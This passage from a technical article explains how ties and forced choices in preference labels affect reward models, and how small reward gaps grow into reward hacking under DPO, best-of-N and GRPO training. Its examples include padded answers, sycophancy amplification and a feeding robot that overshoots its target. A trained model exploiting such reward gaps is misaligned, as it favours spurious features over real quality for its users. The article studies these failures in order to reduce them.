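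The most serious limitation at present is that tie training has been tested only on invented hotels, inserted emojis and simulated features, and the language models had just 1 to 4 billion parameters. Moya and colleagues defend the synthetic tasks by arguing that in real preference data nobody knows which features are spurious, so a researcher can't reverse their correlation with quality and measure the result. That is a good reason to start with synthetic tasks, but the tests don't show whether tie training reduces wordiness or flattery in a model trained on real comparisons, where spurious features are harder to separate from quality than a hotel's street number is.

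### When coin flips help and when they do harm

Random labels on ties can create large accidental reward gaps, but tie training uses them to shrink gaps. Which effect occurs depends on how balanced the labels are, how many ties there are, and whether the network can memorise them.

The labels have to be balanced on the spurious feature itself, so shuffling the order of the responses isn't enough if judges lean toward the longer one. Even labels assigned by fair coin flips are slightly unbalanced by chance. With 560 ties, the longer response's share of wins typically differs from 50% by about two percentage points, which on its own would give length a weight of about 0.08 in either direction. A developer can avoid this by entering each tie twice, once with each response as the winner.

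There must be enough ties that few features predict the flips by chance. The ties must also make up enough of the data to counter the strict pairs, and the tied options must differ in the features that matter. Uninformative hotel ties were as numerous as informative ones and their labels were just as random, but they closed only a little over half as much of the deficit on the reversed test.

Memorisation can undo the benefit, because a network that can learn each tie's random label separately doesn't have to lower the weight on length. The hotel models made only one pass through the data, which limits memorisation. The simulated neural network made eight passes with one random label per tie and still improved, so repeated passes don't always undo the benefit. Entering each tie with both labels, or using a soft label of 0.5, is safer because it leaves no random label to memorise.

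If judges tend to favor a spurious feature when forced to choose between tied responses, the developer could replace their choices on those pairs with balanced labels. The developer would first have to identify the tied pairs, because forced-choice data doesn't show which pairs were ties.

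## What changes when ties are recorded or removed

If judges can report a tie, the developer knows which pairs the judges couldn't rank and has to decide what to do with them. The developer can train the reward model to give each response an even chance of winning, model a tie as a third outcome alongside a win for either response, or drop the pair. Comparing each option with a forced choice on the same pairs gives some idea of how much harm forcing does.

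### Three treatments of a tie

A tied pair can be given a target of 0.5 instead of a winner label. Its loss is then the average of the losses for the two possible labels, so the expected gradient is the same as if a fair coin flip chose the winner. Suppose the two egg answers have a reward gap of 1. A coin flip for the higher-scoring answer widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a flip for the other answer narrows it with a push of 0.73. The average is a push of 0.23 toward zero, which a target of 0.5 gives every time. Whatever the gap, the push from a single coin flip differs from the average by 0.5, and a target of 0.5 removes this noise.

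Recording ties with a target of one half can therefore outperform labeling them by fair coin flips only when data is limited, because the noise from the flips averages out over many labels. It may also outperform using real judges' forced choices because it removes their bias. In the earlier example, judges favored the longer response in 60% of ties, which produced a length weight of 0.405. A target of one half would produce a weight of zero from the same ties.

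A three-outcome loss uses a model that gives ties their own probability, and it scores the reward model on the outcome that the judge reported. Chen and colleagues tried the Rao-Kupper model and another by Davidson from 1970, in which

P(A wins) = exp(r(A)) / D

P(tie) = 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2) / D

where D = exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2)

In the Davidson model, the parameter ν sets how common ties are, and at ν = 1 equal responses tie half the time. A reported tie pulls the reward gap toward zero in both the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models. At a gap of 1, the pull is 0.12 under Davidson with ν = 1 and 0.37 under Rao-Kupper with θ = 3.

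Dropping a tied pair removes its effect on training. It also changes what the model learns about pairs that some judges call a tie and others don't. The table assumes that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3 and that labels are unlimited.

| True gap | Coin flips or a target of one half | Three-outcome loss | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
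| 3 | 2.54 | 3.00 | 3.98 |

Giving ties a target of one half shrinks the estimated gap exactly as deciding them by coin flip does, because each tie counts as half a win for either side. Dropping ties stretches the gap by up to log θ, because the remaining verdicts come from times when the difference looked large. If judges behaved as Davidson's model assumes, dropping ties would give exactly the right gap, and a target of one half would halve every gap at ν = 1. The best way to estimate gaps therefore depends on how judges decide to call a tie.

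Even when the assumed model is correct, the improvement can be small. Liu, Ge and Zhu simulated Rao-Kupper judges with a known reward and compared the three-outcome loss with ordinary training on coin-flip labels. The three-outcome loss reduced the average error in estimated reward gaps by only 0.021 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10.

### How much the noise matters

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares labels that differ only in how noisy they are. It assumes that the average label on a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response, with a tie counting as one half. Any given reward model then has the same expected loss whether labelers must pick a winner or may record a tie (Proposition 4.3).

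Their Theorem 4.9 supports using the finer labels when data is finite. It shows that allowing ties never raises Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models could fit random signs on a dataset of a given size. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model does on new pairs than on its training pairs. The theorem doesn't give the size of the benefit.

To measure it, they took about 77,000 pairs, used a strong reward model to assign each pair a probability that one response is better, and drew labels from these probabilities. For a pair at 80%, a forced label favors the better response 80% of the time. With ties allowed, the better response wins 60% of the time and ties 40%. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, both kinds of label average 0.8, but allowing ties reduces the variance from 0.16 to 0.06. For an exactly even pair, the variance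 falls from 0.25 to zero.

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for two small reward models, over five training runs each.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced winner | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties added about 3.5 points for both models. None of this gain can come from removing a bias, because the forced labels had no bias beyond what was already in the probabilities. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, though, the gain was at most 0.3 points. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of tied pairs, since the finer scale reduces the noise on every uncertain pair.

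### What dropping ties loses

Once a developer drops the ties, no example in the data trains the model to score equally good responses equally. To measure the effect, Liu, Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which they trained with a target of one half. The last column shows the loss on held-out pairs, measured against the strong reward model's probabilities.

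| Share of ties | RewardBench, Llama | RewardBench, Gemma | Loss, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

They conclude that a certain proportion of ties helps reward learning. The evidence from RewardBench accuracy is weak. The best share of ties was 25% for Gemma and 75% for Llama, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy rose by one to two points at the best shares. This is notable because the total number of pairs was fixed, so ties replaced pairs with a winner. When every training pair was a tie, accuracy collapsed, because a model can fit ties perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

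The effect on the loss is much larger. The Gemma model trained without ties had a far higher loss than the 0.69 it would have had by always predicting an even chance. The labeling method explains this. A response that the strong model rates at 60% wins 20% of the time, ties 80% of the time and never loses. Without the ties, only wins are left, so a slight preference looks unanimous and nothing limits the gap. In the first experiment, the Gemma model trained on noisy forced labels had a loss of 0.57. Random labels on uncertain pairs taught that model that those pairs were uncertain. It also had more than twice as much data, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

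Human tie labels show the same pattern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, hired professional annotators to compare generated videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, with a tie option for each. They trained one reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and another with the three-outcome Rao-Kupper loss at θ = 5, with otherwise identical settings. The Bradley-Terry model gave many tied validation pairs sizeable score gaps, while the Rao-Kupper model put most ties near zero and kept large gaps for clear wins.

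Dropping ties also removes their effect on spurious features, which can be good or bad. The next table gives the best-fitting weight on length for the earlier example of 1,000 ties and 1,000 clear pairs with a quality gap of 3.

| Treatment of the ties | Length balanced in clear pairs | Longer answer wins 70% of clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced, longer answer wins 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Forced, fair coin flips | 0 | 0.06 |
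| Target of one half | 0 | 0.06 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0.45 |

Dropping the ties removes the length bias completely only if length is balanced in the clear pairs. If the clear pairs favour length, dropping the ties leaves slightly more bias than keeping their leaning labels, because even ties with a 60% lean towards length kept the weight on length below what the clear pairs alone produce. Recording the ties brings that weight close to zero.

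### Forced winners against recorded ties in DPO

Chen and colleagues compared all the options except a target of one half. Besides the translation models described earlier, they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. To find tied summaries, they trained a DPO model on all the human comparisons. They then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie, which covered about 15% of the pairs.

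Ordinary DPO produced worse translations and summaries when its training data included ties with forced winners than when it used clear pairs alone. This was true at nearly every level of drift from the starting model. When either three-outcome loss recorded the same ties as ties, the models did about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and with less drift.

The reward gaps differed more. The table covers new translation pairs at β = 0.1. For the last two columns, the Rao-Kupper model classifies each pair as a win or a tie based on its gap.

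| Training data and loss | Average gap, clear pairs | Spread of gaps, ties | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87% | 33% |
| Ties with forced winners | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72% | 62% |
| Ties with Rao-Kupper loss | 2.9 | 1.3 | 75% | 72% |

Recording the ties reduced the gaps on tied pairs much more than forcing winners did, without further reducing the gaps on clear pairs. The Davidson loss kept an even larger average gap on clear pairs (4.6), with a spread of 2.0 on ties. No run used a target of one half, so we can't tell whether the three-outcome formula helped or whether removing the arbitrary labels was enough. Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that the simpler option is better because a reward model doesn't need to predict how often judges tie, and a three-outcome loss adds a parameter to tune.

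Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels for language-model responses, so they used two large models to label which HH-RLHF pairs contained equally good responses. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on datasets with different shares of ties, using either ordinary DPO or a DPO version of the Rao-Kupper loss at θ = 5. For each set of tie labels, they used the other large model to judge the results.

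The three-outcome version won more often as the share of ties rose, and it did best when the data contained only ties. DPO normally starts from the reference policy, where every implicit reward gap is zero. A tie loss is already at its minimum there and gives no gradient, so a model trained only on ties should stay where it started and learn nothing about quality. If it still beats ordinary DPO, the likely reason is that training on a few thousand forced verdicts made the ordinary DPO model worse. The result is evidence that forcing a choice does harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from random noise in the verdicts or from a consistent lean.

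The comparison is harder to interpret when there are fewer ties, because the two losses also treat clear pairs differently. At equal scores and θ = 5, a win pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.83 under the Rao-Kupper loss and 0.5 under the ordinary one. When Llama labelled the ties, the three-outcome version won more than half of the decided comparisons at any share of ties above 20%. It did slightly worse with Qwen's labels, and the paper suggests that Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties.

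Liu, Ge and Zhu also tested their correction for datasets without ties. In a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs was 53.3% with ordinary DPO, 55.8% at θ = 2, 60.4% at θ = 5 and 59.6% at θ = 10. A larger model trained with θ = 5 beat ordinary DPO in 54% to 56% of comparisons that had a winner. Rescaling each gap wouldn't change the order of the responses, so it couldn't change the accuracy. The gain must come from some other change in training, so it doesn't confirm that coin-flip labels had biased the gaps.

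### Why the results differ

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared dropping ties with training on them using a target of one half, and the choice hardly mattered. The paper uses preferences to train world models, which predict how an environment changes after an action. A program that knows the true outcome picks the more accurate of two predicted outcomes, and the pair is a tie if both are equally accurate. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the probabilities the world model assigns to the two predictions.

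They tested this in three small puzzle environments, with 10,000 labels and two methods of choosing which pairs to label. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties cut the prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 with one method but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with the other. Most of the differences across the three environments were within the margin of error.

This doesn't conflict with the other results, because the experiment had no forced labels. Its judge made no mistakes and had no bias, so there was no noise or bias for either option to remove. Some of the ties may also have been pairs of identical predictions, which have a gap of zero whatever the model has learned. Ties help when other training has opened a gap between responses that should be equal, which is why Moya and colleagues select ties with large gaps.

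The measured effect of ties also depends on the choice of test. In the experiment by Liu, Pan and colleagues, accuracy barely changed with the share of ties, while the loss fell by a factor of ten. The ranking of models can also depend on how a benchmark counts ties. Published benchmarks usually leave out pairs on which the model expresses no preference, according to *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of video reward models. VisionReward ranks second on IsoVRBench under that rule, but seventh if those pairs count as wrong.

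### What published pipelines do with weak preferences

Developers commonly drop close pairs. Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators to rate the strength of their preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues say the team treated the top two levels as the same in post-training and discarded pairs from the other two. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2 avoided creating most close pairs by sampling several responses and pairing the one their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

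*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) both forced choices and dropped ties. Annotators could call one response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but they couldn't call the two equally good. The researchers wanted to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts, rounded the result to a whole number and removed the 22% of pairs that came out at zero. This rule can discard a real majority along with the ties, because two slight preferences for one response and one for the other round to zero.

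Their data offer some support for forcing a choice. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness ratings. If those preferences reflected quality, a tie button might have lost that information, but they could also have reflected a shared habit. Annotators chose the second response as slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. The researchers suggest that this difference could come from position bias or from an uneven split of stronger models between the two positions.

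Other pipelines keep weak preferences but give them less influence. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, which raised their reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) borrows a steeper scale of 1, 3 and 10 from an earlier reward model, INF-ORM. Pairs with the same quality grade still have a winner but get a weight of 1, while pairs of a good and a bad response get 10. In the example with 1,000 leaning ties and 1,000 clear pairs balanced on length, weighting the clear pairs ten times as heavily lowers the length weight from 0.34 to 0.14, if the quality gap stays at 3. Weighting reduces the effect of a lean but, unlike recording a tie, still rewards the arbitrary winner.

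Training losses that include ties as a third outcome appear mostly in video generation. *Reward Lightning*, a recent system from Tencent, names the Rao-Kupper loss as its training objective. However, the combined formula in its main text covers only wins and losses, with a cap on the gap for easy pairs.

### When a tie doesn't mean equal

All these treatments assume that a reported tie means roughly equal quality, but a pipeline can define ties in a way that makes this false. *SoliReward* (2025), for example, found that a video reward model was less accurate when two separately rejected videos counted as a tie, since one may be much worse than the other. The assumption is also false when two responses are on a par in Chang's sense, even if the judges are careful and the labels are accurate.

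Judges might split 50/50 between the two replies about *Oliver Twist*, the list of interpretations and the loose reflection. If someone then corrected a mistake in the list, judges might prefer the corrected list to the original 95% of the time but still split 50/50 between the corrected list and the reflection.

No scalar reward fits these three results. The even splits require A, B and the improved A to have the same reward, but the improved A's 95% win rate over A requires a gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the three comparisons have equal weight, Bradley-Terry training converges to a compromise of −0.66 for A, 0 for B and 0.66 for the improved A.

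| Comparison | Judges | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 50% | 66% |
| Improved A over B | 50% | 66% |
| Improved A over A | 95% | 79% |

The model is now too confident about the two hard comparisons and not confident enough about the easy one. Neither collecting more labels nor recording the splits as ties with a target of one half would help, because the targets would stay the same. Dropping the splits lets the model learn the full gap of 2.94 between the two versions of A, but then nothing determines where B belongs.

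A three-outcome model is more flexible because it allows ties. If its threshold is wide enough, B can sit halfway between the two versions of A, close enough to tie with both, while the versions are far enough apart for judges to notice the difference. This reasonably describes judges who miss small differences. It fails if someone improves A again and judges notice that improvement too, yet still can't choose between the newest version and B. Leaving noise aside, each noticeable improvement must be larger than the threshold, so the first and last versions are more than two thresholds apart, and B can't be within one threshold of both.

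A judge who presses a tie button may mean that the responses are equally good or that they can't be compared. A developer could distinguish the two by offering separate options, as Christiano and colleagues did, or by applying the small-improvement test to a sample of ties. If the judges prefer the improved response to the other one, a target of one half was probably right for the original pair. If they still can't choose, even though they notice the improvement when comparing the response with its earlier version, the tie is poor evidence that the original responses deserve the same reward.

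## How optimisation turns small reward gaps into reward hacking

A reward model that scores the long egg answer 0.405 above the short one has made a small mistake, which does little damage until a policy trains on the scores. Each training step then pushes the policy towards the long answer, so it can end up giving that answer almost every time, even though the labels only mildly favoured it.

### From a 60/40 lean to a 98/2 policy

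In the formula behind DPO, the policy that best trades reward against drift from the starting policy π₀ gives a response y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses. A reward gap therefore multiplies the starting odds between two responses by exp(gap/β). Developers usually measure drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, so β is also called the KL coefficient.

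The gap of 0.405 is the logarithm of the odds that judges picked the longer answer in a tie, which were 60/40, or 1.5. The formula raises those odds to the power 1/β, so with β = 0.1 the gap multiplies the policy's odds of writing the longer answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A policy that was equally likely to write either answer at the start now writes the longer one 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would reproduce the judges' 60/40 split exactly. But under that penalty, a real quality gap of 3 would multiply the odds by only 20, so a developer who wants fast improvement has a reason to choose a smaller β.

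If the two answers are equally good, the 98/2 policy has lost variety but no quality. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a learned reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Shifting probability between two equally good answers can't lower the true reward, but shifting it to a slightly worse third answer with more of the favoured feature can lower it while raising the learned reward.

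Suppose the policy can also write a padded egg answer, with twice as much extra length as the long answer and a true quality 0.3 lower. If the reward model scores quality correctly but adds 0.405 for each unit of extra length, the short, long and padded answers get rewards of 0, 0.405 and 0.51.

| KL coefficient β | Short | Long | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 1 | 39% | 58% | 3% |
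| 0.1 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | 11% | 89% |

Moderate optimisation mostly swaps one good answer for another. Strong optimisation then replaces the good long answer with the padded one, even though their scores differ by only 0.105. This is reward hacking, and it comes from the same preference that was harmless when choosing between equally good answers.

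### Which behaviours grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much this optimum changes any property of the responses. Let g be the property, for example 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse of this one), their Theorem 1 is

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

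where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses. For the two egg answers at β = 0.1, the covariance is 14.2 and Z is 29.3, so the share of long answers rises by 48 percentage points, from 50% to 98%. If plentiful fair coin flips have closed the gap between the answers, the covariance is zero and the share stays the same at any β.

When g is a yes-or-no property, the change equals

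p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting policy's responses that have the property, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among the responses with and without it. If the starting policy never writes long answers, p is zero and their share stays at zero. If it writes them 1% of the time, the gap of 0.405 raises their share to 37% at β = 0.1.

The exponential gives rare high-scoring responses a lot of weight. Suppose every short answer scores 0, nine in ten long answers score −0.1, and the remaining tenth score 0.5. Long answers then score slightly lower on average than short ones. At β = 1 their share falls from 50% to 49%, but at β = 0.1 it rises to 94%, nearly all of it from the tenth that score 0.5. A reward model can therefore look unbiased on average and still produce a strongly biased policy. Such high scores may come from the large accidental gaps that result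 from one arbitrary label per pair.

Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation, where the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. If that covariance is positive on average over the prompts, some sufficiently weak optimisation makes the behaviour more common. For the two egg answers, the covariance is a quarter of 0.405, or 0.101, which at β = 1 correctly predicts a rise from 50% to 60%. At β = 0.1 it would predict an impossible rise of 101 points. Under strong optimisation, the approximation can also get the direction wrong. In the example with the favoured tenth, the covariance is negative, but the share of long answers rises to 94%.

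These theorems describe an ideal optimum. Shapira and colleagues point out that real training only approximates it, because computing power and model capacity are limited.

### Picking the best of N

Theorem 3 covers best-of-N selection, in which the developer leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of N sampled responses:

average g after selection − average g before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

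U is a response's reward rank, the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. The proof assumes that each sample has a single highest-scoring response. Unlike the KL-regularised optimum, the formula depends only on how the reward orders the responses.

Suppose a model writes long answers half the time, and every long answer scores higher than every short one. Best-of-N selection then returns a short answer only when all N samples are short. It returns a long answer 94% of the time with N = 4, and more than 99% of the time with N = 8. These percentages are the same whether the reward gap is 3 or 0.001. With a gap of 0.001, the KL-regularised policy at β = 0.1 would increase the share of long answers only from 50% to 50.2%.

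Samples usually differ in quality too, so the size of the lead determines how often length changes the order. If quality scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 among both long and short answers, a lead of 0.405 means the highest-scoring of 16 answers is long about 67% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it is long almost every time. The bias therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy's answers are nearly equal in quality.

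Random labels that shrink every reward gap by the same proportion don't protect against reward hacking, because the responses are still ranked in the same order. Balanced ties do help if they shrink the effect of length on reward relative to the effect of quality.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard part of post-training, with rewards from a checking program, an AI judge or a preference reward model.

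The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because of the division, only the relative positions of the rewards matter.

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage of the top response | Advantages of the others |
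|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.043 | 1.73 | −0.58 each |
| 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 each |
| −1.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.31 | 0.63 | −1.73, 0.55, 0.55 |

A response that leads three equally rewarded responses by 0.1 gets the same advantage as one that leads by 1. The table computes the standard deviation by dividing by the group size, as *DCPO* (2025) does. Dividing by the group size minus one would give an advantage of 1.5 in both cases.

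The last row contains a bad response, which widens the spread so much that the lead of 0.1 hardly matters. As the policy improves and stops producing bad responses, the groups look more like the first row. Training then pushes harder toward an arbitrarily favoured response, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

The division also weakens the drift penalty relative to the reward, because GRPO does not divide the penalty. In the first group, the division turns a reward gap of 0.1 into 2.3, while the penalty coefficient β stays the same.

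Small spreads amplify random errors in the same way. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. All else being equal, halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples this limit.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this change with a Bradley-Terry reward model on tasks that a program can't check. Without the division, the trained policy won more comparisons on two chat benchmarks and wrote more varied responses. The division made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

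*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way of adapting the step size to each prompt. Its analysis assumes that every question has one correct answer. Under that assumption, a small spread in rewards means the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so the few exceptions are informative. With a preference reward model, a small spread may instead mean all the responses are about equally good.

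Leaving out the division slows the exploitation of small reward gaps but doesn't prevent it. A lead of 0.1 then pushes the policy a tenth as hard as a lead of 1, but in the same direction, and the closed form gives the KL-regularised optimum.

### Small gaps or extreme scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. The researchers trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO against two reward models. With HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. The researchers argue that images for the same prompt get nearly identical scores, and the division turns trivial differences into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantage". HPSv2 had the more tightly clustered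 scores and failed sooner, which fits this explanation, but the two reward models also differ in other ways.

A more controlled test kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it outscored. The drift towards darker images largely disappeared, and the score on the paper's prompt-following benchmark rose slightly, from 63.6 to 64.3.

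This result doesn't fit the explanation well. Win rates also amplify small gaps, because a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 1, but they remove extreme scores. In a group of eight, an image that scores above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65 under ordinary GRPO. If the eight images have evenly spaced win rates, the top one gets only 1.53. The test suggests that the shape of the score distribution within a group matters, as well as how close together the scores are.

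The full method in *Pref-GRPO* has a judge model compare every pair of images in the group and pick the better one. It reached 69.5 on the same benchmark, and flipping 10% of the verdicts at random lowered the score only slightly, to 67.9. But the judge has to pick a winner even when two images are equally good, so policy training again involves forced choices, and a consistent bias in those choices would directly shift the win rates.

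### Adding ties between acceptable videos

*SoliReward* (December 2025) tested whether adding ties to a reward model's training data improves the policy trained against it. Annotators marked individual videos as pass or fail, for example on whether the people in them looked deformed. The researchers then built 350,000 pairs of a passing and a failing video, with the passing video as the winner, and 150,000 pairs of two passing videos, with a target of one half. The two videos in a pair could come from different prompts.

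They then trained HunyuanVideo, a video generator, using a version of GRPO with groups of eight videos. The human fidelity score comes from the VBench2 benchmark and covers the anatomy, clothes and identity of people in the videos. The motion quality score comes from a separate reward model, VideoAlign.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
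| None (generator before training) | – | 0.8426 | −0.0980 |
| Pass against fail | 77.63% | 0.8693 | 0.1719 |
| Pass against fail, plus ties between passes | 78.27% | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |
| As above, plus ties between fails | 77.78% | 0.8700 | 0.0690 |

Adding ties between passing videos barely changed the reward model's accuracy but more than doubled the improvement in human fidelity from training. More data alone probably doesn't explain this, because the reward model with the most pairs, which also treated failing videos as equal, lost the benefit. The effect also appeared with a different method of extracting the reward model's score, where fidelity rose from 0.8666 to 0.8861. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

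Some parts of the fidelity measure improved more than others. With the main reward model, the identity score rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while the anatomy score rose only from 0.915 to 0.916. With the other reward model, both scores rose by about two points.

The researchers' explanation is that a reward model trained without ties spreads out the scores of good videos. A video with some shortcut feature can then get an unusually high score, and training overfits to that feature. Ties pull the scores of good videos together. The researchers say this leads to smaller advantages, which they observed for the top-ranked videos.

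The smaller advantages at the top must mean that tie training changed the relative spacing of the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinkage, so halving every score would have left the advantages exactly the same.

Ties could do this as in the following invented example. In a group of eight videos, four fail and score 0, three pass and score 3, and one passes but has a shortcut feature and scores 5. The shortcut video's advantage is 1.75, compared with 0.67 for each of the other passing videos. If tie training lowers its score to 3.2, the advantages become 1.10 and 0.97. The policy then learns mostly to make passing videos, with or without the shortcut feature.

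This protection depends on the failing videos. If all eight videos pass, with seven scoring 3 and the favourite scoring 3.2, the favourite's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had scored 5. Ties could still help in such a group if the remaining differences are random and don't favour any particular feature for long. Otherwise, the bias would return as the generator learned to produce more passing videos. The paper doesn't separate groups of only passing videos from mixed ones, so this prediction is untested.

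The study compared adding ties with leaving them out. No run made annotators pick a winner between two passing videos, so the results don't show how much harm forced choices would have done. The researchers recommend these ties only for qualities where the difference between two passes is negligible.

### Accurate rewards and failing policies

The accuracy of the two reward models in *SoliReward* barely indicated how different the resulting videos would be. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had found a similar mismatch between accuracy and results in simulated robots. The robots had tasks such as reaching a target or feeding a person, and the researchers generated preference labels from a known true reward.

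One simulated rater chose between pairs of robot runs according to the Bradley-Terry model, so most of its errors were on runs close in quality. It mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Reward models trained on these labels were at least as accurate on test pairs as those trained on error-free labels, but the resulting policies performed far worse. Increasing the noisy data from 7,140 to 52,326 pairs seemed to make the policies worse still, although the error rate stayed about the same.

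Noise of this kind should average out where there are comparisons, because it is exactly what the Bradley-Terry loss assumes, but a policy can move to behaviour that nobody compared. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards on the feeding task. Noisy labels gave a smaller distance than error-free labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but a larger one on the states that the policies reached (0.164 against 0.130).

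The feeding robot shows how a reward model can fail outside its training data. In most of the training runs, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A reward for length could fail similarly if the policy starts writing answers longer than any the judges compared.

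The robots often failed even with error-free labels, so the noise was not the only cause. The feeding robot succeeded 60% of the time with the learned reward, compared with 99% with the true one. For the reaching robot, the rates were 10% and 83%. The experiments are evidence that mistakes on close pairs can make an existing weakness worse without lowering test accuracy. They used small networks rather than language models, so they don't show how often this happens in chatbots.

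### When flatter rewards slow learning

Flattening the rewards of near-equal responses may also have a drawback, because a policy learns nothing from responses that all get the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives the policy's own responses to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared reward gap between two such responses.

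Their Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on the time policy training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether that is the true reward or the learned one. The limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the limit ten times as long. Theorem 2 shows, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. Perfect accuracy doesn't prevent slow training because a reward model can rank every response correctly and still give the likely ones almost identical scores.

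Researchers tested how a reward's variance relates to learning by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and using a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They made a perfectly accurate but flat reward by compressing the differences between those scores without changing their order. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked responses from the policy (the model being trained) only 59% to 66% of the time. Training with the flat reward improved true quality more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across all the rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28.

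The advantage of high variance did not last. With longer training against the ordinary reward models, true quality stopped improving sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The advantage also does not apply to best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice.

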